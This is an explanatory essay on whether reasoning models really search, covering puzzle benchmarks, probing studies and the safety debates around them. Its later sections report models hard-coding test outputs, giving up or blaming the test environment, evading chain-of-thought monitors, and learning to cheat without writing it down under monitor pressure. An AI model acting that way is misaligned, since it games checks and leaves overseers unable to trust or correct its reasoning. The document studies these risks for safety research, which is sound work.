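Recovering from an error resembles search more than asking a question does. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning and instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks. The reasoning models recovered from errors 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as the instruction-tuned models on three benchmarks, about equally often on two, and less than half as often on LogiQA2, a test of logic. More recovery did not always mean better answers. On one benchmark the recovery rates were 16.8% and 6.3%, but both kinds of model answered about 51% of the questions correctly.

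### Stopping too late or too early

R1's correct traces tend to be shorter than its incorrect ones, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), but this doesn't prove that long reasoning causes errors, because hard problems lead to both long traces and errors. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) provides better evidence because it varies the amount of backtracking on the same kinds of question. Its models had learned from a mixture of direct and backtracking solutions, and starting a trace with "Okay" or "Alright" reliably made them backtrack. Backtracking lowered accuracy on factual questions and raised it on arithmetic with altered rules. When no opening word was supplied, the models backtracked too much on the factual questions and too little on the arithmetic.

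The strongest recent models seem better than weaker ones at matching effort to difficulty. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive spatial puzzles like the ones websites use to tell people from bots. GPT-6 Astra wrote 2.3 times as much reasoning on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote twice as much. For weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the ratio was at most 1.07. But a higher effort setting raised Sonnet 5.5's success rate from 29.6% to 74.4%. The ratios compare token counts, so they don't show whether the extra reasoning went into trying new candidates or checking old ones.

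A model can also stop too early because it has no way to evaluate its attempts. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), models tried over several rounds to reinvent algorithms that researchers had made them forget. Without feedback from a program that checked their solutions, they wrote less in each round and considered fewer ideas. Some gave up or blamed the test environment.

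GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed in opposite ways on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game about reflection in which GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of acting on it. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the analysis covered 160 replays and that both models scored below 1%. These results are from May 2026 and predate the models in *TuringSpace*, so they do not establish a current limit.

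### Apple's puzzles

The best-known criticism of reasoning models' search came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places.
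- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 samples per puzzle size. Non-reasoning models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their token limit.

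The researchers also checked each solution that Claude proposed within its reasoning. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then went on to propose wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the correct solution usually came late, after several wrong ones, as one would expect from a working search. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stuck with an early mistake.

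Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the original experiment had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles that are impossible, since six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that holds three. He also noted that models sometimes cut long Hanoi solutions short on purpose, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked for a program that solves the 15-disk Hanoi puzzle instead of a list of moves, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials.

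Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied, correctly, that output limits could not explain the remaining failures. Solving a puzzle with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The models typically made their first wrong move around move 40.

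*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the same objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

But the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search. A well-known algorithm determines every move, so a player who knows it doesn't need to compare options. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out the steps rather than finding them. Accuracy can also collapse suddenly without a change of method. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time will complete the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks 8% of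 the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. Even *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a *Communications of the ACM* article that is highly critical of the models' results, concedes that many people also go wrong with eight disks.

River Crossing is a better test of search, because most of the difficulty lies in finding a safe sequence of moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which requires up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where far fewer sequences are safe. Difficulty therefore depended more on the number of solutions than on their length. This is consistent with the model searching but missing some branches, though it could also have learned a repeating pattern for the larger boat.

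### Later models on the same kinds of puzzle

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Sudoku. The models had no tools, and a program checked every solution. GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%, and both handled harder levels than older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level of difficulty, while most of the others began to fail at the third.

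Sudoku was the exception. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved even the easiest level, and none of the six models solved anything harder. Utsho and colleagues argue that such abrupt failures indicate pattern matching instead of real algorithms, but the Hanoi arithmetic shows that a small, constant error rate can also produce a sudden drop. They did not test GPT-6 or the other models of late 2026, so the thresholds they found may be out of date.

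A capable model may also succeed by searching less. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) examines Gemini 3 Pro on block-stacking problems, where working out what has to move first is a better method than trial and error. In its traces, the model lists the blocks on top of each one it needs, then removes them in order. The traces grow in proportion to the length of the plan, and they would probably grow faster if the model were trying many alternatives.

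### Answers that come before the reasoning

A written search matters only if it influences the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each point in its reasoning. They also interrupted the reasoning to make the model answer immediately, and had another model judge from the text so far whether the reasoning had reached a conclusion.

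On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the probes and the forced answers often matched the final answer long before the text indicated one. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe put its confidence in one option above 90% from the start. R1 then went through all four options three times, and that confidence didn't change. The answer was apparently already settled, even though the text looks like a search.

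On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and forced answers instead started near chance and improved gradually, at about the same rate as the reader's judgement for R1. The reasoning therefore seems to contribute more when the model cannot recall the answer.

The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* reports that backtracking and similar moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but the paper's figures show a weaker link. In R1's MMLU traces, such moments made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. Boppana and colleagues also found that changes in the text sometimes followed changes in the probe's prediction and sometimes came first, depending on the model, the questions and the settings of the analysis. Backtracking is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but not a reliable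 sign of it.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) studied how models decide whether to call an external tool. A probe could often predict the decision from the model's activations before the model wrote any reasoning. Steering the activations toward the opposite decision reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning then often justified the new decision. The steering results are stronger evidence than the probe alone that the decision can precede the reasoning, but deciding whether to use a tool may take little search.

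In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, the decision seemed to form much later. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe of the model's activations scored at most 0.68 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), little better than a probe that used only the text of the problem. At the end it scored 0.976, but that figure may be inflated because the activations can by then contain a conclusion copied from the text.

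### Removing and replacing steps

*Resampling* tests the effect of a single sentence. Researchers cut a trace just before the sentence, let the model continue many times, and keep the continuations that begin with something different in meaning. They then compare the resulting answers with those the model gives when the sentence stays:

importance = D_KL( answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it )

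This is again the KL divergence, which is zero when the sentence made no difference to the distribution of answers. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applied this method to two models distilled from R1 and found that sentences in which the model set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more influence than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations. Choosing a direction and doubting it are central to search, so this is some evidence that the written search affects the model's answers.

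A low score is harder to interpret. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that an idea removed from one sentence often reappears later in the trace. If the line "D is a dead end" is removed but the same fact appears two sentences later, the answer stays the same even though it depends on that fact. The study therefore also measures the effect of keeping the idea out of the entire trace.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small share of the steps in mathematical reasoning affect the answer and calls the rest decorative, though it describes its own method as approximate. Some of those steps may look decorative only because another step supplies the same information. Exploring a candidate and rejecting it may also look decorative. On the six-place map, a model that explores B and rejects it will answer A, C, E, F, and it may give the same answer if someone deletes the exploration.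 Changing the text to report a road from D to F, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem. OLMo-3's response to planted errors is evidence from this kind of test.

Traces can also leave out computation that happened, as with GPT-5.4's path-star answers or the switches between answers that Cui and Ye observed in Huginn. A model that writes only A, C, E, F may have ruled out B within a forward pass. Experiments that delete sentences from the trace could not detect this, because the trace has no sentence about B.

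## Safety arguments that rest on the difference

Much of the interest in whether language models search comes from concern about AI safety. Some argue that a searching system is harder to keep within the bounds of its training, or that rewarding correct answers makes a model's reasoning harder to read. A more hopeful proposal is to find the search inside a model and change what that search looks for. These arguments concern search in different places, so evidence for one kind of search doesn't necessarily support all of them.

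### Competent at the wrong task

A heuristic has to work across every situation that training might present, while a search can work out the best action for the situation at hand. Hubinger and colleagues infer that search generalises well to new situations, and they worry that it would do so whatever its objective. They call the objective that training rewards the *base objective*, and the one a learned optimiser uses the *mesa-objective*. In their example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might skilfully navigate to the red objects.

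The same thing could happen on maps like the six-place one. Suppose the destination in training was always F, which was also the last letter on every map. A network that searched for a route to the last letter would get every training example right. Given new roads and the destination D, it would find a valid route to F, whereas a network that had memorised its routes would fail to find a valid route at all.

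In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that a direct optimiser with enough computation can diverge arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, so its safety depends on its reward function. An amortised system stays closer to its training data, so developers can also influence it by choosing the data. More computation should make it match the data more closely, which is reassuring if the data contain little dangerous behaviour.

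One reply to Millidge is that reinforcement learning uses extra computation to generate new data. If exploration finds the solutions that a planner would have found, the amortised system learns to produce them too. This seems right for language models trained with RLVR. Wang and colleagues proved that a simple policy gradient amounts to imitating the correct answers a model has just written, but "correct" here means only that the checker accepted them. Training will therefore also reinforce a program that passes its tests by hard-coding the expected outputs.

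### Reward need not be the goal

Reinforcement learning trains a text predictor to repeat and generalise behaviour that was rewarded, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the resulting system wants reward. Millidge classes model-free methods, including policy gradients, as amortised. These methods use reward to determine the updates during training. When a model trained with GRPO later answers a question, nothing in the procedure requires it to represent the reward or compare answers by it. If a model hard-codes test outputs, it has learned a trick that was rewarded in training, which is different from caring about the checker's score.

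However, training without a planner can still produce one, as it did in the Sokoban agents. The planner's objective can also differ from the reward. These agents lost points for every step but did not choose routes by measuring their length. This is a harmless, small-scale case of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

The reassurance is weaker for language models than for Sokoban agents, because pretraining has already taught language models about rewards and graders. A model could therefore begin reinforcement learning able to reason about what a grader will accept, and training could strengthen that reasoning. A chain of thought that mentions "reward" would be weak evidence of such reasoning, since the model might use the word to mean doing the task well.

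The argument also depends on a searching system having a reasonably stable objective. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is an assumption, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such an objective. Reasoning models give some reason to doubt the assumption, because they can search well without an objective that lasts beyond the prompt. A model solving a Countdown puzzle, for example, looks for a way to make 32 because 32 is the target in the prompt, and it will look for a way to make a different target in the next puzzle.

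Hubinger and colleagues' argument depends on search happening inside the trained system, most naturally in its activations. The evidence for such search is much stronger in small networks and game-playing systems than in large language models. If an optimiser instead formed across several forward passes, as Millidge allows, an observer might see from the model's text that it was heading for F instead of D, provided the text reflects what the model is doing.

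### Rewarding results instead of human reasoning

Abram Demski argued in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024) that reinforcement learning weakens that connection. GPT-4's training gives it no incentive to use words in unusual senses when it reasons step by step. If the written steps improve the answer, that is probably because the reasoning they express is good. The training of o1 instead rewards any text that leads to better answers. A model can earn that reward by reasoning better, but Demski thinks it could also learn odd phrasings that work as prompts to itself, or eventually a private language. He quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who suggested that models would stop thinking in English once developers did reinforcement learning properly.

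Demski also regards imitating people as a fairly safe training target. A model that has absorbed ordinary human concepts doesn't treat killing all living things as a cure for cancer, but he doubts that its version of those concepts would survive strong optimisation. A related argument is that imitation puts little pressure on a model to exceed human ability or plan ahead, because the model only has to predict the next token, while rewarding a whole answer favours planning. The claim about planning is too strong. Next-token training already teaches a model to prepare somewhat for later tokens, though only reinforcement learning rewards it for *writing* a token that will help later.

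The main reply in both debates is that written search is easier to read than search in activations. Suppose a large model and a small one do arithmetic equally well, but the large one answers immediately and the small one has learned through reinforcement learning to write out its steps. An overseer can inspect more of the small model's work. Reinforcement learning might therefore be the safer way to reach a given level of ability.

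Critics object to holding ability fixed in the comparison, because reinforcement learning also makes models more capable. They add that every written token still comes from a forward pass that nobody can read. Both points are fair, and the disagreement is partly about what developers would do otherwise. Written search looks good if the alternative is a bigger model that reasons silently, but worse if the alternative is to stop at a weaker model.

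In the discussion under Demski's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who has proposed ways to keep written reasoning honest, ranks four kinds of system from safest to least safe:

1. Pretrained models with a little reinforcement learning from human feedback, run by external programs.
2. Models trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep the text faithful to the reasoning.
3. The same models without those measures, so that the text may turn into a specialised language.
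4. Models that pass activations from step to step without turning them into words.

He expects capability to run in the reverse order, which would give companies a reason to move down the list. Coconut, which uses continuous thoughts, belongs in the last group. Kokotajlo values readable reasoning because it lets developers notice when their training has failed, though he does not think it makes a model share their goals.

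One measure for the second group is paraphrasing, in which another model rewords the reasoning and the original model continues from the new version. If "the road through B ends at D" becomes "B leads only to a dead end", the useful fact survives, but a signal hidden in the choice of words should not. Demski thinks this could help if the paraphraser varies the wording enough and cannot be manipulated by the text. Rewarding a model for writing text that looks readable would not be enough, because such text can still carry hidden patterns.

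Another reply to Demski is that backtracking relies heavily on what the model learned about language in pretraining, so the model may not easily develop a private language. The experiments on priming and on the word "wait" support the claim about pretraining, since reward mostly strengthened habits that models already had. They don't show that the words used in those habits would keep their ordinary meaning under much longer training.

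### Has the reasoning stayed readable?

Researchers usually test *monitorability*, a weaker property than complete faithfulness. It is how well an observer, often another language model, can predict something about a model's behaviour from what the observer can see, such as the chain of thought. A trace can leave out part of the reasoning and still reveal that the model is cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls monitoring these traces a unique opportunity for safety but warns that they are incomplete. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which models' written reasoning left out influences on the answer or justified the answer afterwards. The link that Demski wants to preserve was therefore already weak before o1.

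Early evidence on how reinforcement learning affects monitorability was encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations. In some of them, researchers changed the model's environment, such as by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change had affected the answer. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the first steps and did not fall much afterwards. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found gains during RLVR, but their size depended heavily on the training data. Training with longer contexts could reduce the gains even when it improved performance.

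OpenAI also tested something close to the main reply to Demski. It pretrained models of different sizes, trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same problems, and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, though it used more computation. This supports the view that work done in text is easier to oversee than work done in activations. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and one departed from the trend.

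In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. But by September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and better able to control what it wrote in its chain of thought. The evidence came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, though Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November release, the next version was better still at evading monitors in some tests.

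These results support Demski's concern more than his proposed mechanism. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at the company, attributed the decline to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture. A more capable model may need to write less down. Astra and Sol also differ in pretraining data and other respects, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reward.

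The effect of reward depends on what it applies to. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* separates reward for the output, such as passing a test, from reward for the reasoning text, such as a penalty whenever a monitor flags it. The two can conflict. If cheating passes the test and admitting to it is penalized, the model gets the most reward by cheating without writing it down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor could have this result. It also describes work by Anwar and colleagues, who added an objective to RLVR meant to prevent a loss of monitorability.

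Developers have sometimes applied such pressure by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses training runs at OpenAI in which the graders could see the reasoning text. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, and Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood notes that Anthropic has made the same mistake.

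People who read raw traces disagree about how far the language has drifted. In the discussion of *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, one participant accepts that some models use words strangely but calls the published examples cherry-picked. Another argues that Anthropic's more readable traces reflect training pressure on the text itself. If so, a trace in good English could be less informative than a strange one.

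### Changing what a search is for

If a model contained a search with a separate target, developers might be able to replace the target. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that the model has developed a general-purpose search and an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends. Researchers would find both and make the concept the search's target.

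This puts the third test for search to practical use. If the edit worked, it would remove any mismatch between the rewarded objective and the one the model pursues. Developers would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that a model's concepts of the things people care about could be very fuzzy.

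Critics in the discussion of Wentworth's post doubt that a learned search process could be separated so cleanly from its target. A model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot examine 10^100 plans. It might generate ten and choose the best, in which case most of the selection happens while it generates them. Narrowing 10^100 plans to ten takes about 329 bits of selection, and choosing one of the ten takes 3.3. A new target would affect the final choice, but the model might still propose the same kinds of plan.

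Efficient searches also rely on knowledge about their goal. If someone wanted the chess engine Stockfish to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its methods for judging positions would be of little use. Wentworth replies that some heuristics can be generated for any goal. For instance, ignoring the walls of a maze gives a straight-line distance to any destination. It is less clear what the equivalent would be for following a user's intentions.

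There may also be no single target to replace. A capable system could use the same search for many subproblems, each with its own goal. Wentworth would change only the "outermost call", which sets the overall task, and leave the system free to choose its subgoals. He thinks something similar could work on a person, since people can already pursue almost any task a job gives them, though the result would be unusually single-minded. His critic expects trained systems to rely less on search and more on behaviour tuned to their training domains. Leela is some evidence for this view, because the late layers that sometimes override its look-ahead might also override a new target.

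Wentworth's proposal assumes that the model searches within its activations, where the target is hardest to find and edit. If the model writes out its search, a user can change the target by changing the prompt, though the text may not control the answer. If an external program runs the search, developers can replace the scoring rule directly, but the new rule can only choose among the candidates the language model proposes.
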